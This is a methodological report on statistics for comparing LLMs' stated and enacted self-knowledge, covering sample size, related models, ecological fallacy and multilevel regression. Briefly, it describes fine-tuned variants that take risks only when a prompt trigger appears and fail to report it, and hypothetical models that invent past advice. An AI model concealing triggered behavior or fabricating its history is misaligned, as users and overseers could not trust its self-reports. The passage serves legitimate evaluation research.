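Two functions do pair a self-judgment with a result on every question. One is the yes-or-no test described in the first section. The other, *meta-evaluation*, asks for a confidence percentage after each answer, sorts the answers into ten confidence bands, and compares each band's average confidence with its share of correct answers. Like the altruism gap, this method compares levels, so a model that reports 60% confidence on every question and gets 60% right would receive a perfect score, although its confidence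 doesn't help identify its errors. The paper reports only one number per model for each function, so readers can't reconstruct the two-by-two tables that would show whether a model's doubts are about the questions it gets wrong.

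## How many models a comparison needs

In a model-level comparison, each model supplies one point, so the sample size is the number of models. Writing more questions adds data to an item-level comparison, but in a model-level comparison it only makes each point more precise, which reduces the attenuation described in the previous section.

For each of his 20 prompts, Contreras correlated self-reported verbosity with people's ratings of the replies to that prompt. The correlations averaged 0.22 and were positive for 13 prompts, and a test that treats the prompts as independent samples gives *p* = 0.008. But the same 25 models answered every prompt, so this result is not evidence about other models, though it is decent evidence that these 25 would show a positive correlation on new prompts. The interval that applies to other models, −0.18 to 0.70, includes zero.

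### Intervals, significance and power

A correlation can't exceed 1, so an estimate of a strong correlation has more room to be too low than too high. The *Fisher transformation* removes this lopsidedness by converting *r* to a number with no upper limit:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

Estimates of z roughly follow a bell curve around the true value. Their typical error, the *standard error*, is 1 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of models. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

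Suppose a tester observes *r* = 0.5 across 11 models, the number in Kocielnik and colleagues' study of stated intentions. Then z is 0.549 and its standard error is 1 ÷ √8, or 0.354. The interval for z runs from −0.144 to 1.242, which converts back to −0.14 to 0.85 for *r*. The calculation doesn't use the number of questions.

The table repeats this for larger samples. The third column gives the smallest correlation that reaches *p* = 0.05, the usual cutoff for significance. The last two columns give the *power*, the chance that a study reaches that cutoff when the true correlation has a given size.

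| Models | 95% interval around r = 0.5 | Smallest significant r | Power if true r is 0.3 | Power if true r is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | −0.14 to 0.85 | 0.60 | 14% | 34% |
| 25 | 0.13 to 0.75 | 0.40 | 31% | 73% |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.28 | 56% | 96% |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.20 | 86% | over 99% |

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which takes about 85 models if the true correlation is 0.3 and about 29 if it is 0.5. Contreras estimates that a correlation of 0.4 takes about 50 models, twice as many as he had.

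Small samples also exaggerate the correlations they detect. With 11 models, only a correlation of 0.60 or more is significant, so if the true value is 0.3, every significant positive result will be at least double that. Readers who see only the significant results will greatly overestimate the correlation.

For the altruism study (*r* = 0.363 across 24 models), the Fisher formula gives −0.05 to 0.67, almost exactly the interval Andric reported. For Contreras's verbosity result, the formula gives 0.01 to 0.69, which just excludes zero, but his published interval starts at −0.18. He used a *bootstrap*, which doesn't assume a bell curve. He drew 25 models at random from the original 25, allowing repeats, and recomputed the correlation. He did this 10,000 times and kept the middle 95% of the results. The much lower starting point suggests that a few models produce most of the correlation, and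 that it weakens or reverses in draws without them.

### When a correlation settles down

Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, simulated 100,000 studies for each of several true correlations. They added participants to each study one at a time, from 20 to 1,000, and recorded the sample size after which the estimate stayed within 0.10 of the true value.

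When the true correlation was 0.2, the estimate had settled by 238 participants in 80% of the simulated studies, so the paper recommends about 250. Stronger correlations settled sooner. A correlation of 0.5 needed 143 participants, or 34 if errors of up to 0.20 are acceptable. A study of 11 models is smaller than the smallest simulated sample.

They also give a real example from an online survey, where the correlation between two personality scales was 0.69 after 20 people had responded and 0.26 after 274.

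The paper describes the tolerance as 0.10 on the Fisher scale, but a bug in the original code applied it to *r* itself. nicebread gives both versions in *corEvol*, the repository with the corrected code. On the Fisher scale, the required sample size is about 260 whatever the true correlation, so the advice hardly changes.

These simulations concern people, but the arithmetic is the same for models. Large samples of models exist. For example, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard. However, the models in samples that large are seldom unrelated to each other.

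### Models that are related

The formulas above assume that every model is an independent draw. Contreras's 25 models came from 17 developers, including four from OpenAI and three each from Anthropic and Google. He points out that models of different sizes from one developer share training data and methods, so his effective sample is smaller than 25. If each developer's models were identical, he would have 17 data points, and the interval around a correlation of 0.5 would widen from 0.13–0.75 to 0.03–0.79.

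A standard approximation covers the cases in between. Let m be the number of models per family, a the share of variation in the verbal scores that lies between families, and b the same share for the behavioral scores:

effective number of models ≈ n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × a × b]

With 24 models in six families of four, and a and b both 0.6, the effective number is 24 ÷ 2.08, or between 11 and 12. The tester has paid for 24 models and gets roughly the 11-model row of the table. The loss depends on both scores running in families. If behavior doesn't, b is 0 and nothing is lost. (The approximation assumes equal family sizes and a true correlation near zero.)

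Models in the same family seem to give similar self-assessments. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in several benchmarks. Models that said yes unusually often on one benchmark tended to do so on the others, and Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident.

Most measurements of similarity between models compare which questions they get wrong. Kim and colleagues looked at questions that two models both missed and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models this happened 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. On a larger leaderboard it was 42%, against about 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between accurate models, even when they shared neither.

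Other studies convert the overlap into an effective number of models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine models used as judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimates an effective number of 2.9 for 17 models that answer questions about images.

The figures 2.2 and 2.9 should not go into the Fisher formula, because they describe how much a vote improves when more models join it. A vote improves very little if every model misses the same questions, but these shared misses lower all the models' averages equally and so have no effect on a correlation across models. Relatedness harms the correlation only when related models depart from the overall average in the same direction. The more relevant figure in *Hidden Clones* is therefore the difference between pairs within a family, whose results correlated at 0.67, and pairs from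 different families, at 0.53.

Even that difference isn't universal. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on estimation questions and did not detect a difference in similarity between same-family pairs and other pairs. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors were from different families, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Grouping models by developer is a sensible default but only a rough guide to which models resemble each other.

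### One extreme model, or many similar ones

Suppose ten models each state between 28 and 32 of the 40 self-facts and use between 18 and 22, with no correlation between the two counts. Adding a much older model that states 20 and uses 10 raises the correlation to 0.82, entirely because of that one model, and the Fisher interval of 0.43 to 0.95 excludes zero. A rank correlation is less affected, at 0.26, because it reflects that the older model is last but not how far behind it is. In the altruism study, gpt-oss-120b had a milder effect of this kind.

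The opposite problem arises when the models are too similar. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 across everything from tiny models to flagships, but a tester compares only recent flagships, whose verbal scores are half as spread out. If u is the ratio of the two spreads, the expected correlation in the narrower group is:

u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

With u = 0.5, the correlation is 0.35. The number of models needed for 80% power triples from about 20 to about 60, although the relationship between the two scores has not changed. A correlation across models therefore depends partly on which models the tester chose, and studies with different ranges can report different correlations without contradicting each other.

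### Checks that don't need more models

The simplest check is a scatter plot with every model labeled, which would make the old model in the example above easy to spot. Moran and Whiting published one for each benchmark, plotting accuracy against how often the model said it could answer. Contreras plotted each model's self-description beside its human rating.

The tester can also leave out one model at a time, then one family at a time, and report how much the correlation changes. Contreras dropped each developer in turn, and no correlation of 0.20 or more changed sign. However, the group of questionnaire statements that made up the verbosity trait changed considerably without OpenAI's models.

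*Resampling by family* uses the bootstrap described above, except that each draw picks whole developers and includes all of their models. This widens the interval where it should be wider. The method works poorly with only a handful of developers, because many draws will consist mostly of one company's models.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, applied several such checks to a different question, whether more capable models make better forecasts. On long-range forecasts of a simulated world, more capable models tended to do worse, with a rank correlation of −0.42 across 28 models (interval −0.72 to −0.02). The result held when they left out each company in turn and when they kept only one model per release line. It also appeared within ten OpenAI models (*p* = 0.008), where differences between companies can't explain it. Researchers studying self-knowledge could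 run the same checks without collecting new data.

### Making models by fine-tuning

A tester who runs out of released models can make more by *fine-tuning*, which is additional training on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning can turn one base model into dozens of variants that behave differently.

Betley, Bao and colleagues used this approach in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained models on choices between a risky and a safe option, such as a 50% chance of a large reward or a smaller guaranteed one. Some variants were trained only on risky choices and others only on safe ones, and the examples never used those labels. After training, the variants could report their new tendency when asked to describe themselves, without examples of their choices in the prompt. Self-reported and actual risk-seeking were also correlated across variants.

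Under this design, the models can't have copied a description of themselves from the training examples. But as Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) note in *Self-Interpretability*, the training that made a model take risks may also have made it call itself risk-seeking. In that case, the model wouldn't need any access to its own tendencies to describe itself that way.

Later work on the mechanism fits the shared-cause reading. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the risky and safe training on Gemma 3 12B and found that it mostly added one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. Training only such a pattern, with the rest of the model unchanged, also produced the self-descriptions. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, got similar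 results with models trained to write insecure code. The patterns for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, so the ability to report one habit probably doesn't come from a general ability to report habits.

Wang and colleagues also trained variants to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. These variants made the right choice on almost all new examples but did poorly when asked whether they had such a trigger. Behavior can therefore change without a matching change in self-description, at least when the behavior is conditional.

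Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, deliberately separated self-reported from actual risk-taking in four open models. They added patterns to the models' internal activity without fine-tuning, then measured behavior in a card game and a balloon-pumping game and self-reports on two questionnaires. Patterns built from descriptions of risk-taking people shifted the self-reports in 31 of 40 tests and the behavior in none of 40. Patterns built from the model's own choices in a game shifted behavior in all 16 tests but self-reports only weakly. When the researchers combined the two kinds of pattern with opposite signs, self-reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69–89% of cases.

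This looks inconsistent with Wang and colleagues, who found that one pattern was enough for both. The patterns built from choices kept only 7% of their effect when moved to the other game, so they may have been too narrow. A pattern that means "turn over more cards" would not obviously change answers to a questionnaire about risk, whereas Betley's training covered many kinds of choice.

### What variants can and can't show

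A tester who makes the variants also chooses how far apart they are. Suppose ten variants trained to be risky and ten trained to be safe differ on average by four standard deviations in both self-report and behavior, where a standard deviation is the typical spread within each group. The correlation across all 20 will be 0.8 even if the two measures are unrelated within each group. This correlation would show that the models' self-reports reflect whether they were trained to be risky or safe, but not that they reflect how risky or safe each model became.

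Training models on graded amounts of harmful data would test this better. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes eleven variants of a Qwen model trained on medical answers, with the share of subtly harmful answers ranging from 0% to 100%. The researchers trained two of the mixtures again from a different random starting point to measure how much results vary between runs. Asking variants like these to rate their own harmfulness would show whether the ratings rise with the share of harmful answers in the training data.

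Plunkett and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring many preferences within each model. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to imitate 100 imaginary people, each with random preferences about one kind of purchase, such as how much ceiling height matters in a condo. The importance the models said they gave each feature correlated with the importance implied by their choices, at 0.54 (interval 0.47 to 0.62) for GPT-4o and 0.50 (0.42 to 0.59) for GPT-4o-mini. The intervals are narrow because there were 500 features per model. This item-level result from two models can't show whether models that report their preferences better also follow them better.

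Comparing variants of one base model tests whether training that changes a model's behavior also changes its self-description. A hundred variants of GPT-4o can answer that question precisely for GPT-4o, but the sample size for a claim about language models in general is still the number of base models. Kocielnik and colleagues used four in their steering experiments. Comparing released models instead tests whether existing differences between them, due to size, data and years of separate development, are correlated across the two measures.

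Variants are also harder to interpret for self-facts than for tendencies. A model trained to take risks is more risk-seeking, so a changed self-description is accurate. A model trained to invent lease advice it supposedly gave last week still has no memory of last week, so it should still answer no to "Do you remember our earlier conversations?" If its answer changed to yes, stated and enacted self-knowledge would be correlated across the variants, but only because the training had damaged both.

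## Why the two levels can disagree

In Mancoridis and Hitzig's study, consistency was associated with medical mistakes across models but not within any one model. With only ten models, the difference could be due to chance. But the two levels can disagree even with unlimited models, unlimited facts and no measurement noise, because a model-level correlation does not depend on which facts make up each model's totals.

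### Four models, from weak to strong

Suppose four models are tested on the same 100 self-facts. Model A states 20 correctly and uses 20, B states 40 correctly and uses 40, C states 60 correctly and uses 60, and D states 80 correctly and uses 80. Each model uses the facts it states correctly at the same rate as the facts it misstates. For example, A uses 4 of the 20 facts it states correctly and 16 of the 80 it misstates, or 20% of each.

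| Model | Stated and used | Only stated | Only used | Neither | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 24 | 24 | 36 | 0 |
| C | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 0 |
| D | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| All four together | 120 | 80 | 80 | 120 | 0.20 |

The model-level correlation is exactly 1, and the item-level correlation is 0 in every model. Model D, for example, uses 80% of the facts whether or not it states them correctly.

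The last row treats all 400 results as if they came from one model. The models used 120 of the 200 correctly stated facts (60%) and 80 of the 200 misstated ones (40%), which gives a phi of 0.20. This *pooled correlation* is not evidence that any model acts on what it states, because a correctly stated fact is more likely to come from C or D, and those two use more facts whether they state them correctly or not.

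### Splitting the pooled correlation

The pooled correlation splits into a part due to differences between models and a part due to differences within them. When model D states a fact correctly, its result is 1, which is 0.5 above the average of all 400 results (0.5). Of this gap, 0.3 is the difference between D's own average (0.8) and the overall average, and 0.2 is the difference between this result and D's average. Every verbal and behavioral result splits in the same way.

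To get a correlation, we first multiply each verbal gap by the matching behavioral gap and average the products over all the results, which gives the *covariance*. Because each gap has two parts, each product expands into four terms. Two of these terms multiply a between-model gap by a within-model gap, and each sums to zero over all the results because a model's gaps from its own average add up to zero. The covariance is therefore the sum of a between-model part and a within-model part.

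For the four models, the between-model part is the average of 0.3 × 0.3, 0.1 × 0.1, 0.1 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.3, which is 0.05. The within-model part is 0, so the total is also 0.05. The correlation is this total divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which are both 0.5, or 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.20.

Written for correlations, the general formula is:

pooled r = (η_V × η_B × r_between) + (√(1 − η_V²) × √(1 − η_B²) × r_within)

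Here, η_V² (eta squared) is the share of the variation in verbal results that lies between models, and η_B² is the same share for behavioral results. The term r_between is the model-level correlation, with each model weighted by its number of facts if those numbers differ. To get r_within, we subtract each model's averages from its results and correlate what remains. In the example, both shares are 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.2, so the formula gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20.

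The two correlations enter the formula as separate terms, and one can hardly be predicted from the other. The pooled correlation also depends on the weights, and the between-model term has a weight of only 0.2 even though A and D are 60 points apart. When models are more similar, the pooled correlation will be close to the within-model one, but a tester still can't tell from it how much the differences between models contributed. It's better to report the two parts separately, and a regression can estimate both at once.

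### Three models that point the other way

Suppose three other models are each tested on 100 facts. Model E states 90 correctly and uses 30, F states 80 and uses 40, and G states 70 and uses 50. Each model uses only facts that it states correctly.

| Model | Stated and used | Only stated | Only used | Neither | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 30 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 0.22 |
| F | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0.41 |
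| G | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 0.65 |
| All three together | 120 | 120 | 0 | 60 | 0.41 |

The model-level correlation is −1 because the models that state more facts about themselves use fewer. Something like this could happen if developers trained some models heavily on descriptions of themselves and also trained them to go along with users. These models would recite their limits well, but if a user asked for the lease advice they gave last week, they would make it up.

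A company that chose the model with the best verbal score would get E, which uses the fewest facts. But none of the three models ever uses a fact it misstates, so within each model a wrong answer perfectly predicts that the fact won't be used. The between-model term is only −0.03 because the models' averages are close together, while the within-model term is 0.44. The pooled correlation is therefore 0.41, and readers can't tell from it that ranking the models by verbal score reverses their ranking by facts used.

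### Literacy in the 1930 census

Social scientists faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), Robinson objected that researchers who studied crime, voting and birth rates without data on individuals often correlated percentages for whole areas and treated the result as a finding about individuals.

Robinson (1950) showed how much a correlation between groups can differ from the correlation between individuals, using figures for Americans aged ten and over in 1930. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 among individuals, while the correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was 0.773 across the 48 states.

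For birthplace, the two correlations even had opposite signs. About 9.9% of people born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the United States, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive among individuals, at 0.118. Across states, it was −0.526. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population had better schooling, so states with more immigrants tended to have lower illiteracy rates.

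Robinson explained the gap with an equation equivalent to the one above. He pointed out that the percentages depend only on the totals in each state's two-by-two table, and many different tables can have the same totals, as with models S and T.

The correlations also became stronger when he merged the states into the census's nine larger divisions, reaching 0.946 for race and −0.619 for birthplace. Merging groups reduces the share of variation that lies between them, so the correlation between groups usually has to be stronger to produce the same pooled correlation. Similarly, if a tester averages each developer's models into a single point, the correlation across developers might look stronger than the correlation across models, even though the tester has no new evidence.

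The sociologist Hanan Selvin coined the term *ecological fallacy* in 1958 for the mistake of inferring a link at the level of individuals from a link between group averages. In a study of self-knowledge, each model is a group and its facts are the individuals. It would be an ecological fallacy to conclude from the model-level correlation of 1 in the first invented example that D is more likely to use the facts it states.

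### Reversals

In *Simpson's reversal*, the pooled data show a link in one direction while each group within them shows the opposite. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, illustrate this with a simplified version of graduate admissions at Berkeley. Overall, the university admitted 84% of the men and 78% of the women. But one faculty admitted 91% of men and 97% of women, and the other admitted 20% of men and 33% of women. The reversal arises because 300 of the 1,000 women applied to the more selective faculty, compared with 100 of the 1,000 men.

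The same kind of reversal can occur when the groups are language models. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether a measure computed from a model's internal representations predicts how well the model's ability to identify names transfers from one African language to another. Within each of three models, higher values of the measure went with better transfer (correlations of 0.60, 0.37 and 0.51, with 132 language pairs each). Across all 396 pooled results, the correlation was −0.18. AfriBERTa, the model with the highest average on the measure, also had the worst average transfer.

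A tester who pools confidence ratings across models could make the same mistake. If a weak model gives most of its answers 90% and a strong one gives most of its answers 70%, higher confidence could go with lower accuracy in the pooled data, even if each model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Subtracting each model's averages before pooling avoids this.

Reversals can also occur for self-facts, but only when the models are very different. Suppose one model states 90 of 100 facts and uses 20, all of them among the 90, and another states 20 and uses 90, including all 20. Phi is 0.17 in both models and −0.41 in the pooled table. Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which 1.67% of randomly generated sets of two such tables produced a full reversal. That rate depends on how the tables are generated, but it suggests full reversals are uncommon. A pooled number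 that is only too high or too low, as in both invented examples, is probably more common.

### Averages that describe few individuals

Psychologists face a similar question when they measure many people once and draw conclusions about what happens within each person. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) gives the example of typing. Experienced typists are both faster and more accurate, so across people, faster typing goes with fewer errors, even though any one typist makes more errors when speeding up.

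They then checked how often this matters, using six datasets in which people repeatedly answered the same questions or had their heartbeat recorded. For each pair of variables, they computed the correlation across people at a single moment and across moments for a single person. In a sample of 78 people, some of them with anxiety or depression, fear and avoidance of activities correlated at 0.46 across people but only 0.23 on average within a person. The averages roughly agreed in four of nine such comparisons and differed in the other five.

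Individuals also varied a lot around the average. The standard deviation of the within-person correlation between fear and avoidance was 0.23, as large as the average. If the correlations follow a bell curve, about one person in six had a correlation below zero. Fisher and colleagues stress that the spread was two to four times larger across individuals than across group datasets. That ratio is less informative than the size of the individual spread, because their group datasets contain the same people at different moments and should give nearly the same correlation each time.

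The parallel with models is imperfect, because a person's data points come from different moments and a model's come from different facts. But here too, an average within-model correlation may not describe the model a company plans to use. The average phi for E, F and G is 0.43, but a correct statement predicts G's behavior much better than it predicts E's.

The opposite mistake, the *individualistic fallacy*, is to assume that a pattern within individuals must also hold between groups. Within each of E, F and G, stating a fact is associated with using it, yet the models that state more facts use fewer. Loney and Nagelkerke (2014), in *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, argue that epidemiologists became so wary of the ecological fallacy that they came to trust individual data too much. For example, cyclists who wear helmets may also be more careful,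 so comparing individuals can overstate how well helmets protect them. Comparing injury rates before and after a helmet law can be more informative, because the law changes how many people wear helmets without making anyone more careful. This assumes that the law affects injuries only through helmets, which may not have been true in Australia, where the law seems to have discouraged cycling.

The closest equivalent for a language model would be an experiment in which a developer adds self-descriptions to the model's training and compares its enacted self-knowledge before and after. Here too, if the added text also teaches the model to turn down requests, the model will do better on matched tasks for reasons other than stating more facts.

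### What totals alone can tell

Many benchmarks publish only total scores. For example, a benchmark might report that a model states 30 of 40 facts correctly and uses 20, but not which ones. In 1953, the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis showed that totals like these still limit how much the two groups can overlap, an approach now known as the *method of bounds*.

At most 20 facts can be both stated and used, because the model used only 20. At least 10 must be both, because only 10 misstated facts are available to account for the 20 that it used. In general, for *n* facts:

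largest of (0, stated + used − n) ≤ both ≤ smaller of (stated, used)

The table applies this to three sets of totals.

| Facts stated and used, of 40 | Facts that are both | Share of stated facts used | Share of misstated facts used | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 stated, 20 used | 10 to 20 | 33% to 67% | 0% to 100% | −0.58 to 0.58 |
| 38 stated, 36 used | 34 to 36 | 89% to 95% | 0% to 100% | −0.08 to 0.69 |
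| 30 stated, 2 used | 0 to 2 | 0% to 7% | 0% to 20% | −0.40 to 0.13 |

The number of facts that the model both states and uses can vary by as much as the smallest of four totals: facts stated, misstated, used and not used. The bounds are therefore tight only when one of these totals is close to zero. In the second row, a company can be confident, without seeing any individual result, that the model uses about nine in ten of the facts it states. In the third row, it can be confident that the model uses almost none of them.

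However, the bounds from a single pair of totals can never establish that stating and using are linked, because the number of facts we would expect to be both stated and used if there were no link always falls inside them. That number is stated × used ÷ *n*, which is 15 in the first row. In the second row, the company knows how models like D behave on facts they state, but whether a wrong answer is a warning depends on two misstated facts that we can't learn anything about from the totals.

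Totals for groups of facts are more informative than overall totals. Suppose the 40 facts consist of 20 about memory, of which the model states 20 and uses 18, and 20 about tools, of which it states 10 and uses 2. The model then states all 18 of the memory facts it uses, and it both states and uses between 0 and 2 of the tool facts. This narrows the number of facts both stated and used from between 10 and 20 to between 18 and 20, and phi is between 0.35 and 0.58. The association is positive, but it comes from the difference between the two topics. Among the tool facts, a correct statement might still not help predict whether the model uses the fact. Benchmark publishers could provide subtotals like these with no extra effort.

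The statistician Leo Goodman proposed a bolder method in the same year. It fits a straight line to the groups' totals and uses the line to estimate the rates within the groups, assuming that these rates are unrelated to the totals. For models A to D, the percentages stated and used are equal, so the method would estimate that the models use 100% of the facts they state and 0% of those they misstate. In fact, D uses 80% of both and A uses 20% of both. For E, F and G, it would estimate that the models use 20% of the facts they state and 120% of those they misstate. The impossible 120% shows that the assumption is wrong, but the totals for A to D would not reveal the error.

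### Capability as a common cause

The most likely explanation for a high model-level correlation is *general capability*, the tendency of models that do well on one test to do well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. The benchmarks ranged from science questions to simulated office work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The *first principal component*, a single weighted combination of the scores, accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Some of the configurations are the same model at different settings, so there are fewer than 96 independent models.

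*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that all 15 pairs among six benchmarks correlated positively, but that a coding test and a hard general-knowledge test correlated at only 0.04. A self-knowledge test could be just as weakly correlated with other tests, but none of these batteries includes one.

Still, capability probably raises both scores. A more capable model has probably retained more of what its training text said about AI assistants, which helps on verbal items. It may also be better at noticing that a request to repeat last week's advice depends on something missing from the conversation. Both scores could then rise together across models even if each model is no more likely to use the facts it states than the facts it doesn't, as in models A to D.

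If the verbal and behavioral scores each correlate at 0.8 with capability and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.40 is enough for statistical significance, so capability alone could produce a significant correlation between the two scores.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked for this with safety benchmarks. They computed a capability score for each model from the first principal component of its results on ordinary benchmarks, then correlated these scores, across models, with results on each safety benchmark. MT-Bench, which tests how helpful a model's replies are, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability, higher than the average correlation of 0.68 between pairs of capability benchmarks. The models are old, but a tester can apply the same check to verbal and behavioral scores.

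The next step is a *partial correlation*, which estimates how closely two scores go together among models of equal capability:

partial r = (r_VB − r_VC × r_BC) ÷ √[(1 − r_VC²) × (1 − r_BC²)]

V is the verbal score, B the behavioral score and C capability. If V and B each have a correlation of 0.8 with C, an observed r_VB of 0.64 gives a partial correlation of 0 controlling for C, and an observed r_VB of 0.80 gives 0.44.

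A partial correlation of 0 doesn't prove that stated self-knowledge is useless, though. More capable models may use more self-facts because they know more of them, and holding capability constant would remove that effect along with any coincidental correlation. Zhu makes a similar point about release dates, which closely track the main dimension of benchmark scores, so adjusting for them also removes real progress.

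Capability should matter less for tendencies, since being cautious or long-winded isn't a matter of getting something right. This may partly explain why Contreras found an average correlation of only 0.09. So a correlation of 0.6 in a study of self-facts would not show that models know their limits better than their habits.

### What averaging is good for

Averages also have advantages, mainly because individual results are noisy. Suppose a model is exactly as likely to state each fact as to use it, with a probability of 40% for half the facts and 60% for the rest. The underlying rates are perfectly correlated, but with one verbal result and one behavioral result per fact, the expected phi is only 0.04, and a tester would conclude that there is no link. With 50 trials of each kind per fact, the expected correlation between the averages is 0.68.

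This kind of averaging doesn't risk an ecological fallacy, because each point is still one fact in one model. Averaging the within-model correlations of several models doesn't risk one either. Blandfort and Pawar rely on such averages because they scored each model's predictions on only 7 to 33 conditions per evaluation, so any single correlation could be far from its true value. In some cases the noise in the measured behavior was about as large as the real differences between conditions, even with 50 samples on each side of a comparison.

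Averaging over different facts changes the question, sometimes to the right one. It reduces noise, as the Spearman–Brown formula describes, and it can reveal a cause that no item-level test would detect. Suppose D uses more facts than A because it habitually checks whether a request depends on something it can't access. The habit would help D both use facts about memory, files and web pages and answer questions about them. Since D has the habit whatever the fact, the habit can't explain why D uses one fact and not another, and the item-level correlation could be 0. Only a comparison with models that lack the habit would reveal it.

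The totals for A to D fit this explanation and general capability equally well. Kievit and colleagues recommend intervening on individuals to answer causal questions, which is easier with models than with people. Testers could train copies of A to check what each request depends on, then see whether the copies state and use more facts while their scores on ordinary benchmarks stay the same.

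## Studies that estimate both levels on the same data

The formula in the previous section splits a pooled correlation into a part between models and a part within them. Researchers usually estimate both parts with a regression, which also gives a confidence interval for each. The economist Yair Mundlak proposed this method in 1978 for data that follow the same units over time.

### Splitting a predictor in two

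A simple regression predicts whether a model uses a fact (B) from whether it states the fact correctly (V):

B = β₀ + β × V + error

With yes/no results, the slope β is the rate of use among correctly stated facts minus the rate among misstated ones. For the invented models E, F and G together, β is 0.50, because they use half of the facts they state correctly and none of those they misstate. This slope mixes the item and model levels, just as the pooled correlation does.

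Mundlak's regression replaces V with two predictors. For model *m* and fact *f*:

B_mf = β₀ + β_W × (V_mf − V̄_m) + β_B × V̄_m + e_mf

- V̄_m is the share of facts that model *m* states correctly. For E it is 0.9 in all 100 of its rows.
- V_mf − V̄_m is the deviation from that share. For E it is 0.1 for a fact it states correctly and −0.9 for a fact it misstates.
- β_W, the *within slope*, is how much more often a model uses the facts it states than the facts it misstates.
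- β_B, the *between slope*, is how much average use rises from one model to another as average stated knowledge rises.
- β₀ is a constant, and e_mf is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Since each model's deviations add up to zero, only V̄_m contains information about which models score higher overall.

For models E, F and G, the within-model slope β_W is 0.57 and the between-model slope β_B is −1. The three models use the facts they state correctly more often than those they misstate, by 33, 50 and 71 percentage points. β_W is an average of these gaps, with more weight on models that misstate more facts. The between-model slope means that if one model correctly states ten percentage points more of the facts than another, it uses ten points fewer. For models A to D, β_W is 0 and β_B is 1.

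The simple slope is the average of these two slopes, weighted by how much of the variation in V lies at each level (*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, 2026). In the example, 96% of the variation lies within models, and 0.96 × 0.57 − 0.04 × 1 gives 0.50 again.

Some researchers keep V as it is and add V̄_m to the regression, as *On the fairness of single round-robin tournaments* (2026) does in its study of European football clubs. The coefficient on V̄_m is then the *difference* between the two slopes, which is −1.57 for E, F and G. Testing whether this coefficient is zero is a convenient way to check whether the levels differ, but reading it as the between slope would be a serious mistake.

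The meaning of "within" also depends on how a study groups its data. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) applies the split to language models solving puzzles but groups the results by puzzle, so "within" refers to comparisons between different models on the same puzzle. This is closer to what this report calls the model level.

### The version for yes/no results

The straight-line version can predict a 120% chance of use. It also ignores the fact that rows of the grid come in groups. Forty rows from one model share whatever makes that model good or bad at matched tasks, and all the rows for one fact share whatever makes that fact easy. A logistic regression with *crossed effects* deals with both problems:

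ln[p_mf ÷ (1 − p_mf)] = β₀ + β_W × (V_mf − V̄_m) + β_B × V̄_m + u_m + w_f

Here p_mf is the probability that model *m* uses fact *f*, and the left side is the log of the odds. The new terms are u_m, which raises or lowers the odds for model *m* on every fact, and w_f, which does the same for fact *f* across all models. The effects are "crossed" because every model is tested on every fact.

The regression treats u_m and w_f as random draws from normal distributions and estimates the spread of each. A simpler approach gives every model its own free constant, but those constants absorb all the differences between models, so the between-model slope can't be estimated. *Feeling Left Behind?* (2026), a study of European regions, uses random effects for this reason.

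β_W now translates into an odds ratio. If it is 1.1, the odds of use are e^1.1, or about three times, as high for a fact the model states. β_B describes a jump from stating no facts to stating all of them, so it's easier to read in steps of ten points. For models A to D it is about 4.5, which means that stating ten points more multiplies the odds of use by about 1.6.

A tester with 25 models and 40 self-facts would run the analysis as follows:

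1. Make a table with one row for each pair of model and fact, 1,000 in all, and record V and B in each row.
2. Calculate each model's average V, and subtract it from each of that model's V results.
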